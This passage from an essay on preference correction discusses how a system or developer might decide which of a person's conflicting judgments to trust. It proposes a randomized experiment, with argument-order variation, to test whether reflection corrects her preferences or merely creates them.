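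All of them need some account of how her values lead to her behaviour, and a rule for deciding which of her judgments counts when two conflict. Neither has to include an opinion about whether music is better than television. A developer can assume that Mara judges better when she is rested and informed, and leave the trade-off between the two to her. In that sense, correction requires outside assumptions about when she is in a position to judge, but not an external judge of her values. A developer can easily start judging her values anyway, for example by counting her as informed only once she prefers the quartet.

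Mara could settle some of these questions herself by telling the system in advance which kinds of second thoughts to trust. Her instructions might also be adaptive or mistaken, but they would be hers, and she could revise them.

Stable answers aren't enough to show that self-correction works, since the resigned patient's answers are stable too. A researcher could take 40 of Mara's trade-offs and choose 20 at random. For those 20, Mara would try both options where possible, read the relevant facts and think the choice over. For the other 20, she would only answer the same questions again. If self-correction works, some of her answers in the first group should change and then stay changed for six months, including after bad days and after she hears the best arguments for her old answers. The second group would show how much her answers drift without these steps.

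The researcher should also vary the order of the arguments. Several people could go through the same process, with half of them hearing the cases for the options in the opposite order. If the order makes no difference on average to their final exchange rates, the process is probably correcting errors. If those who hear about music first end up valuing an hour of playing at 4 hours of television, and the others at 1.5 hours, the process is producing the preferences it was meant to uncover.
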